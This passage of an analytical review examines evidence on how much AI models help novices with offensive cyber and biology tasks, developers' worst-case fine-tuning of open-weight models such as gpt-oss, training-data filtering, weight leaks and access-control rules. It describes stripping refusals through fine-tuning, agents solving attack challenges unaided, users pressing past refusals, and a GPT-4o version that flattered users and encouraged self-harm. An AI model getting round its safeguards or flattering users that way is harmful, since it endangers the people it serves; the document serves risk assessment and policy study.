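RAND, an American research organisation, ran two studies with the same set of computer security challenges. The first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), tested whether chatbots help people below expert level carry out attacks. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the study. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, attempted three chains of challenges, each covering an attack from beginning to end. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half worked without AI.

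Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants, but the gains in completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant.

A trial of this size could miss a real effect. If half the participants were novices, about 39 had AI and 39 did not, and the standard error of the difference between these groups can be as high as 11 percentage points. A true gain of 18 points could then fail to reach significance. Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences weren't significant either.

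AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it did more to give them some basic skills and the motivation to continue than to help them at every step. Half the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times, so the results partly reflect how often the models refused to help.

In the second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the first trial had up to eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process got stuck.

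Two things changed between the studies, the models and the role of the person.

| | Models of 2025 | Models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person consults a chatbot | Almost nobody completed the harder chains | No result |
| An agent program acts directly | No result | Claude Code solved every challenge |

Without the two missing results, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better models rather than from removing the human intermediary. Using agents may well account for a good part of it. An agent runs a command, reads the error and tries again within seconds, while a person has to copy the command, make sense of the error and decide whether to carry on. Agents had already done well in Palisade's first contest in March 2025, but most did badly in the second. Neither contest used RAND's challenges.

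The second study also has weaknesses. Not every run started from scratch, because one model used progress that another had already made on a target, which saved time and money. Nobody tried to detect or stop the attacks. And RAND's staff operated Claude Code themselves. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install the program could now do the same. That is plausible given how simple the prompts were, but they didn't test it with novices.

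### Novices in a laboratory

An agent could do all the work in the security challenges, but laboratory work still requires a person to carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience five biological tasks to complete over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that normally screen for dangerous biology. The staff who assessed the results did not know each participant's group.

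Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence, and completing all three was the main measure of success. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five people without (6.6%). The difference is a single participant, so this result is very little evidence about whether models help. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% would succeed with models and 18.8% without. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares the outcome with a survey in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had expected 27% to succeed with models and 12% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

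Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. It estimates that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both a moderate harm and a large benefit, but the model gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. People with access to AI also had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

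Participants in the trial varied widely in how they used the models, although everyone had four hours of training in prompting before being assigned to groups. Some barely used the models while others used as many as 1.4 million tokens, and 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. On the only task with enough successes to analyze, heavier users did not do detectably better, and earlier experience with AI made no detectable difference to how much people benefited from the models. The link between use and success is only a correlation, and people who are struggling may ask more questions.

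*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. A lack of manual skill and poor prompting therefore don't fully explain the participants' difficulties. According to the same analysis, by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, models from 2026 give more accurate advice on the points that the 2025 models got wrong. The models might help more if the trial were run again today, but correct advice doesn't guarantee success in the lab.

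The models' test scores had suggested a quite different result. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) note by one of the trial's authors. Experts wrote those questions in technical language and included the relevant facts. A novice in a lab may not know which facts are relevant, or notice that an answer is wrong.

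### People who do worse than the model alone

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 members of the British public on tasks done entirely in writing, so manual skill can't explain a shortfall. Participants read short descriptions of medical problems and had to say which conditions might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

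When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right care in 56.3% of cases, and their users did so in fewer than 44.2%. Both users and models contributed to the failures in their conversations. Users left out details that the model needed, and when the model made a correct suggestion among several others, they often didn't adopt it.

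A simple formula shows how a person can lower a model's score. Let p be the model's accuracy when it gets the whole task, k the share of its correct answers that survive the exchange with the user, and c the share of its wrong answers that the user puts right. The pair's accuracy is

$$s = pk + (1-p)c$$

An answer can fail to survive because the user described the problem badly or rejected the answer. With p at 94.9% and s below 34.5%, k can't have been more than about 36%, even if users corrected no mistakes. The formula also shows that users can add less as models improve. A user who corrects every mistake can add 50 points when p is 50%, but only 5 when p is 95%. At 95%, a user who spoils one correct answer in ten loses 9.5 points.

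Novices also scored lower than the models on written biology tests. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people without biological expertise questions and programming tasks from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with models outscored experts without AI on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

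Yet the models often did even better on their own than the novices did with them. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For models alone, it gives the best single model's accuracy, except on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where it gives the models' average.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3 | 49.2 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2 | 60.5 |
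| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8 | 21.1 |

The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to the novices, who couldn't know in advance which model would do best. The last row probably overstates the novices' performance relative to the models, because the novices could search the web, and a few found questions from this test posted online in full, while the models answered from a single prompt. Only ten people took the written tests, and they alternated between working with and without models, so the individual figures are rough.

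More than 80% of the people with models tried to verify the models' answers, but people who deferred to the models more did better. A novice who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one will sometimes discard the right one, which lowers k without raising c. The only test set on which models brought no gain was one where both groups had received the scientific paper behind the task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed the need for a literature search, which models might otherwise have helped with.

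The biology tests and the medical trial together suggest that users can easily avoid much of the loss when someone has already written the task down, because pasting in the whole text and keeping the model's answer takes no expertise. The loss is harder to avoid when users have to describe the situation first, as patients do.

### Whether experienced users succeed more often

If using a model is a skill, people should get better at it with practice. The March 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use Claude, compares newer users with those who signed up at least six months earlier (Anthropic, 2026). The longer-standing users' conversations had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared users on the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 after also controlling for the model, the type of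 use and the country.

These figures don't show that anyone learned. Early users of a new technology tend to be more technical than later ones, and people who got poor results may have left. Suppose 100 people sign up, half of whom succeed in 75% of their conversations and half in 60%, for an average of 67.5%. If 35 of the weaker half give up within six months, the remaining 65 people average 71.5%. The average has risen 4 points, as much as Anthropic found, although nobody improved. Anthropic discusses both problems and says it will need to follow users over time to separate them from learning. Another limitation is that a model judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

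Knowledge of the subject seems to make a larger difference than time spent with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, not in programming, so an accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a script must follow counts as an expert. The table compares sessions with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value. "Verified" success requires hard evidence, such as passing tests, and "trouble" means evidence that something went wrong, such as errors or failed tests.

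| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a user needs a working grasp of the subject more than mastery of it. A software background mattered much less. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those run by people in software jobs reached verified success, compared with 29% for everyone else.

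The ratings may exaggerate the effect of expertise, because Claude judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around, so a user whose session happens to go smoothly may look more expert. Anthropic also can't observe whether anyone used the code afterwards.

Evidence is mixed on whether novices or experts benefit more from AI. In RAND's first trial, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports the opposite from a Hack The Box security contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a good deal from agents, but less-skilled teams did not. Unlike RAND's participants, though, these teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have differed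 in other ways, so this is weak evidence.

Training people to think about a problem can also help in ways that a model doesn't. Bocconi University, working with OpenAI, ran a randomised experiment with more than 1,000 students. Both access to ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning improved the students' work on a real assignment. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* describes the two effects as distinct and complementary.

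### Whether the user's skill will keep mattering

These studies may mean that a lack of skill in using models is a lasting barrier, so only skilled users will get a model's full capabilities. Or the barrier may be specific to chatbots and shrink as agents take over the work.

RAND's second study is the best evidence that the gap between users will shrink. Everyday use has moved in the same direction. In the June 2026 Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one took a single prompt. Anthropic also rated how much each session left to the model's judgement on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than chats on average, and 0.26 points higher among sessions that used Sonnet, so the difference isn't only due to people running stronger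 models in Claude Code. However, these figures measure how much people delegate, not how good the results are, and people who choose Claude Code may be more willing to delegate in the first place.

The evidence that the barrier will last also comes from agents. Novices in Claude Code reached verified success about half as often as other users, although the agent did most of the work. The gap between software workers and everyone else stayed at about five percentage points over the seven months, even as better models raised both groups' success rates.

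The kind of task explains much of the disagreement. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the user is given the goal, and finding the hidden text proves success, so the user has almost nothing to contribute. Most work has no such clear goal or proof of success. In a typical Claude Code session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Agents now make many of the decisions about how to do the work, where skill at prompting and programming used to matter, but they still depend on someone who knows what to ask for and can judge the result.

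Lack of prompting skill will probably be a weak barrier, and lack of subject knowledge a stronger one wherever the user has to define the goal or check the answer. Safety testers should be wary of treating trials with chatbots as an upper bound on what unskilled people can do. RAND's first trial, published in May 2026, tested models available in August 2025, and a follow-up a month later had already overtaken its result. METR notes that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial to estimate the worst that current models could enable.

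Under either reading, users still need knowledge from outside the model. A model can't examine a patient or handle laboratory equipment for its user. Participants in the laboratory trial, with and without models, named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. Participants also had an easier task than they would have had outside the trial, because they worked in a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or set anything up.

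Novices can learn manual skills, though. Hong and colleagues expected one of the core tasks to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, as the physicists Collins studied learned to build lasers. Yet 55% of the participants who had only the internet completed it within the eight weeks, as did 69% of those with models. Better advice may reduce the number of failed attempts, but people still have to do the work by hand.

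## Developers' worst-case tests and the record of leaked weights

A developer can't take back weights once it has published them, so before release it has to predict what the most capable and determined outsider could do with them, including by training the model further. The trials in the previous section are little help with this because the participants did not modify the models. Some developers have tried to simulate such an attacker themselves, and a few leaks provide limited evidence of what outsiders do in practice.

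### How hard a developer should try

Google DeepMind's standard, described earlier, is to find the score that a model could reach with about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make. Shah and colleagues also considered a stricter rule, requiring the developer to put in more effort than the attacker probably would, after adjusting for the quality of that effort, but they thought this was probably too conservative and a poor use of effort for improving safety.

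That judgement makes more sense for a model that stays on the company's own computers. If someone finds a better way to use such a model, the company can add safeguards or restrict access. It can't do either for copies that thousands of people have downloaded, so underestimating the model's capabilities does more harm and extra testing before release is more valuable.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

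OpenAI came close to the stricter rule with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that many of the hosts discussed earlier serve. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff fine-tuned the model before release to score as high as they could get it to in biology and computer security. They left out AI self-improvement, a third risk that OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to a dangerous level there.

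They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. At the price of $3 per chip-hour used earlier, $1 million buys about 330,000 chip-hours, a little under half of the maximum Prime Intellect could have used for INTELLECT-3. They also assumed that the attacker couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, which matters because anyone who could would gain much less from the weights file.

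OpenAI's staff used the company's most effective internal methods of reinforcement learning, so they probably had better tools than the attacker they imagined. They trained one version of the model, which had a web browser, on biology questions from public and internal sources. They trained another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the hardest, professional-level challenges for the final test. They also made sure neither version would lose points by refusing.

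OpenAI wanted to know whether any version would reach the level it calls High. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, to create known biological threats. OpenAI mainly compared the versions with o3, a model of its own that it had judged to be below High. The table shows how the biology version compared with o3 and other open-weight models of summer 2025.

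| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 1 point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory procedures) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers on biological risk) | Lower | No clear difference from DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 |
| TroubleshootingBench (failed experiments) | Lower | Clearly higher |
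| Average of four tests by SecureBio | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 with a browser |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available, but wouldn't advance them substantially. They didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they underestimated what an attacker could get out of those. The lead of gpt-oss was therefore smaller than it looked, which strengthens their conclusion.

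Most of the gain in biology came from the browser and the absence of refusals. On the Gryphon questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the experts' 20%. Strong experts score 54% at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and the model still scored lower after training aimed at that weakness. Letting several copies of the model vote on the answer didn't help either.

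The extra training did very little to improve performance in computer security. The fine-tuned version did slightly better on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 scored higher. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and two ways of using more attempts, none of which added more than 4 percentage points.

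Someone with enough computation could still make progress by brute force. Wallace and colleagues extended the curve of success against number of attempts and estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker searching a downloaded program for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to break into a working system might not be able to, because each failure can alert the defenders. If each attempt had only a 1% chance of discovery, the chance of making 367 attempts unnoticed would be about 2.5%.

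According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even this fine-tuning did not bring gpt-oss-120b to High. The margin in biology may have been narrow. The model scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests. In July 2025, weeks before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI began treating a newer product than o3, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology as a precaution.

### How the test could have fallen short

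Wallace and colleagues give three reasons why their scores may be too low:

- The training data were fairly small and didn't cover every skill. They included many cryptography puzzles, for example, but no previously unknown flaws in real software.
- The agent programs were simple. Other researchers had improved results with programs that keep track of progress and hand parts of the work to other copies of the model. Specialised security software or combinations of several models might also have helped.
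- Many harmful abilities depend on knowledge more than on reasoning. An attacker might gain more by giving the model the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

The second reason looks the most serious for the security result. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging how long a command could run, misreading a tool's output or abandoning a promising approach. Cursor's later work on Kimi K2.5 shows that long reinforcement learning on realistic tasks can improve a model's performance as an agent. gpt-oss is smaller and had already had extensive training of this kind, so it may have had less room to improve. But methods developed since August 2025 could well raise its security scores above those OpenAI measured.

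The study also points out another weakness in comparing a new model only with existing ones. Suppose five open-weight models come out in turn, each scoring 3 points more than the previous best. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, yet together the five releases add 15 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider a model's absolute level of capability as well. They expect that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open-weight models could reach High.

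Two outside organisations checked parts of the work. SecureBio supplied the four tests in the last row of the table. METR reviewed the methods and results before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked for suggestions that would improve the elicitation or add tests (METR, 2025). They had to concern catastrophic risks and be feasible within 14 business days, using data OpenAI could obtain. A reviewer can spot missing steps under these conditions, but can't propose six months of additional training. Neither check replaces having a second team start from the same weights and try to beat OpenAI's score, as ByteDance did with DeepSeek's score.

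People who have improved gpt-oss for biological weapons since its release may not have said so, because they have good reason to keep it secret, whereas a company that improves it for programming would want to publish its score. This makes OpenAI's prediction hardest to check for biological weapons, where it matters most.

### Models that never learned the material

A developer can also try to limit the capabilities anyone could extract from a model by keeping certain knowledge out of its training data from the beginning.

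In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data. For others, they filtered out documents about biology that could help with weapons. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a second program to restore harmless documents to the final stage. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

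O'Brien and colleagues measured the missing knowledge with questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test of related but fairly harmless facts. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, against 25% for random guessing, and this flaw would have hidden the effect. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also built a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on tests unrelated to biology did not fall.

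Next, the researchers tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the models on two passes through 24,453 documents about the missing subjects, which took about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning the material, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

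Thousands of documents did not fully supply the knowledge this model had never acquired, whereas a handful of good examples could restore most of a hidden ability in the password experiments. The tasks and models differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the results fit the earlier finding that teaching an ability takes far more information than bringing out an existing one. Shah and colleagues' test of true removal is that restoring an ability should take about as much effort as creating it. A model that never saw the material passes this test almost by definition, except for anything it can infer from related subjects.

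The ceiling is lower only for a given budget, though. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not a large amount, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. Each of their fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which costs about $100 at the price used above. Good data cost far more. WMDP's data and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting suitable documents could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a good deal of expert help. The barrier for a filtered model is therefore mostly specialist knowledge, which a well-funded group can pay for but a lone amateur usually can't.

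Data may be a weaker barrier for models trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who can fine-tune such a model on public biological datasets, which cost little or nothing to obtain.

A filtered model can also use knowledge supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An additional safeguard could suppress this, but no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. In the terms used at the beginning, such a prompt supplies the capability instead of extracting it. The distinction doesn't matter to an attacker, but the attacker must first find the right passage, and can then often learn the answer by reading it.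 The model adds only what it can work out from the text, which was probably little for these small models and could be much more for a large one.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that removing only part of the data achieves less. The company filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full datasets. The two did about equally well in biology. Perhaps half the data is enough to learn most of the material, or perhaps gpt-oss learned it from other data. The result also suggests that an attacker would gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing half, although Wallace and colleagues list the documents removed as hazardous among the things that might still raise its score.

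All of O'Brien and colleagues' evidence comes from small models and short factual questions. The models performed well below the best models of their size and had no training in following instructions or using tools. The method also seems to work for precise facts but not for general behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out offensive text got models that were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that a failed attempt to restore knowledge gives only a lower bound on what someone else could restore.

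### Two leaks

Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. These were base models, but within weeks outsiders had trained versions that followed instructions. A Stanford team spent less than $600 in total to generate 52,000 example answers with an OpenAI model and fine-tune the smallest LLaMA model on them, producing a model called Alpaca. Institutions like Stanford could get the weights directly from Meta, so Alpaca shows more about what a small team could do with the weights than about what the leak made possible.

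Several such models looked nearly as good as ChatGPT at first. Gudibande and colleagues examined this kind of imitation later in 2023, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. The imitations had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and people who compared the answers often rated them as highly as ChatGPT's. But on tests with right and wrong answers, the imitations had closed little of the gap on anything that their training examples didn't cover.

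ChatGPT ran on different and stronger weights, so this was not an elicitation gap as defined here. The episode does show that outsiders can cheaply bring out a base model's capabilities, and that the resulting model can seem more capable than it is. Anyone who judged the danger of the leak by how fluent the new models sounded would have overestimated it. LLaMA's holders also had few published recipes to work from in March 2023, so INTELLECT-3 is a better guide to what a skilled team can do with a base model now.

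The French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024, after users noticed that a model of unknown origin posted online gave answers very similar to those of Mistral's own model. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had posted a compressed copy of an older model. Mistral had made that model by training Meta's Llama 2 further. It had already been post-trained, so people who downloaded it could use it immediately and got much of the benefit of Mistral's work.

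In both cases the weights leaked from people the developer had given them to, without a break-in at the developer's own systems. Both leaks became known because the person responsible posted the file publicly. A spy or a competitor would keep the file private, and the public might never learn of the theft.

### What few known thefts can show

Few cases of malicious actors stealing a model's weights have come to light, according to a Reuters report from around 1 October 2026 (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version). The report covers letters in which Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on China, asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their models' weights. The companies did not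 immediately comment.

Senators had asked similar questions in a list that the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published on 30 April. They asked whether companies believe they can robustly secure their weights against Chinese attackers, and how many people have direct or indirect privileged access to the weights. Members of Congress have to ask because little of this information is public.

A short list of known thefts could mean that few have happened, that victims keep quiet, or that they haven't noticed. Suppose that a fraction d of all thefts becomes public, independently of one another. The chance that n thefts leave no public trace at all is

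$$P = (1-d)^n$$

If no theft of a given kind, such as theft by a foreign government, has come to light, one can reasonably rule out only the values of n for which P is below 5%.

| Share of thefts that become public | Number of thefts that silence makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 or more |
| 20% | 14 or more |
| 5% | 59 or more |

Nobody knows d, and it is probably much lower for spies than for people who post files on forums. Recent thefts may also take years to surface. The record is evidence against thieves regularly stealing and publishing leading models, because many people would notice that. It provides very little evidence about thefts by anyone who wants to keep the weights secret.

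The record of leaked weights also doesn't show that theft is difficult. In *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), RAND sets out defences against 31 kinds of attack that it considers highly feasible for organised criminals or insiders. Some potential thieves may have had an easier way to get what they wanted. Alper reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have described many cases in which Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek trained models on the answers of American ones. This method, called distillation, needs no access to the weights. Others could download a strong open-weight model for free.

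There is even less evidence about what thieves can do with a model once they have it. Khanna wrote that the theft of one advanced model's weights by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click. That claim assumes the thief could run the model, and get about as much out of it as its developer does, before the developer moved on to a better one. The two leaks can't test this assumption, because LLaMA was a base model that its developer had hardly post-trained and the Mistral model was an old one in compressed form. The companies that further trained models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot had the developers' permission and often their documentation. No public case shows a capable organisation working in secret with the stolen weights of a leading private model, so any estimate of how well it would do has to rely on these indirect comparisons.

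## What the evidence implies for access controls on weights

People who set rules on who may hold a model's weights are assuming something about what the holders could do with them. If every holder can extract the same capabilities, they only have to decide who gets the weights. Otherwise, they also have to consider who each holder is, what it already knows, and how long it would need to catch up with the developer.

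### What a delay is worth

In an invented case, a developer scores 80 on a test with its own model and then stops improving. An outsider who obtains the weights starts 40 points behind, and the gap halves every four months. After t months it is

$$G(t) = 40 \times 2^{-t/4}$$

The gap is 20 points after four months, 10 after eight and 5 after a year. Whether this delay helps depends on the score at which the model becomes dangerous. If that score is T, somewhere between 40 and 80, the outsider reaches it after

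$$t = 4 \log_2 \frac{40}{80 - T}$$

months.

| Dangerous score | Time until the outsider reaches it |
|---|---|
| 40 or less | None |
| 60 | 4 months |
| 70 | 8 months |
| 75 | 12 months |
| 78 | 17 months |

The outsider's lack of skill gives no protection if the danger begins at 40, and the only useful control is then to keep the weights away from the outsider. If the danger begins at 78, the people at risk have 17 months to prepare.

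The starting gap depends on who holds the weights. A company that has hired several of the developer's staff might start only 10 points behind, a level the first outsider would take eight months to reach. A leaked recipe that immediately halves the gap would save the outsider four months. The speed at which the gap closes also varies. ByteDance caught up with DeepSeek in about two months, but the gap might close much more slowly for work that no program can check.

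### Access that can be withdrawn

A company that sells access through a service can respond when customers find a dangerous use for its model. In the invented case, suppose a score of 60 is dangerous and the company needs a month to notice and react. Customers who improve at the same rate as the outsider could misuse the model from month four to month five, while someone who holds the weights could keep misusing it after that.

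*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference between closed and open weights with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

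A company deciding whether to offer a model as a service can therefore consider what customers are likely to achieve before it reacts. If it is deciding whether to publish the weights, it has to allow for the highest score anyone will reach while the model remains useful. The risk from theft is between the two. Theft is as irreversible as publication, but if the thief keeps the weights private, only one organisation can extract capabilities from them, and it can't draw on improvements to the model shared by others.

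### RAND's classes of thief

The best-known scheme for protecting weights comes from RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts and assessed 38 ways to steal a model. The scheme has five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, or experienced ones attacking at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs |
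| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | Rare operations by the most advanced states |

The measures become stricter at each level. At SL2 the weights stay on servers and off employees' own devices. At SL3 staff can use them only through software that makes copying difficult, and at SL4 hardware limits how fast data can leave the system.

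These classes rank attackers by their ability to steal a model, not by their ability to use it afterwards. RAND assumes that a successful thief needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. This assumption is reasonable for a post-trained model, since most hosts of open-weight models come close to the reference score, but much less reasonable for a base model, which still needs post-training. For planning security, though, overestimating the thief is safer than underestimating them.

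The ability to steal a model and the ability to use it don't always go together. A criminal gang may be good at breaking into networks but know little about training models. A disgruntled researcher may be a poor hacker but already has access, and knows the developer's methods better than any outsider. Both belong to the SL3 class, yet the researcher might be able to use the model almost as well as the developer from the start.

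Many developers' safety frameworks, according to RAND, define their levels by the attackers that the company should be able to keep out, though in 2024 none yet had concrete plans for security measures. When Google DeepMind tests its models, it tries to match the effort of a motivated bad actor. A developer therefore has to consider both an attacker's ability to steal the weights and its ability to use them. If it expects a state to steal the weights, it should also test what that state's engineers could do with them.

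### The European duty to match misusers

The safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires companies to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also test the model with agent programs and tools like those people will probably use with it. The code lists fine-tuning, prompting and additional inference compute among the elicitation methods, and calls for elicitation that is at least state of the art. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and the safety chapter applies only to the few companies that make the most advanced models.

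The code is more specific about thieves than about misusers. It defines outside attackers without state backing as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The elicitation duty contains no such figures, so each developer must decide whether its misuser resembles a lone amateur or a company like Cursor. The duty also doesn't specify how far ahead the developer must look. For a model offered as a service, matching today's misusers may be enough, but for published weights the relevant misuser may be someone who starts two years later with better methods.

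Another part of the code allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. Quick tests can be misleading, though. On the buffer overflow tasks described earlier, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo scored almost the same with Meta's simple prompt and 20 attempts, but GPT-4 Turbo scored far higher in Google's agent program. A regulator who saw only the first result would have judged the two models equally safe. The code does require a wide safety margin for such uncertainty. Among other conditions, it also requires that the developer know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

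### The American rule on weights and its replacement

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department tried to control the export of weights directly. Its rule on the spread of AI required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. According to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, the department wanted to keep such models from people who might use them for biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance.

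Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* sets out what the rule covered. It applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a total that included any fine-tuning. The department thought that no existing model met the conditions yet. Three groups were exempt:

- published weights;
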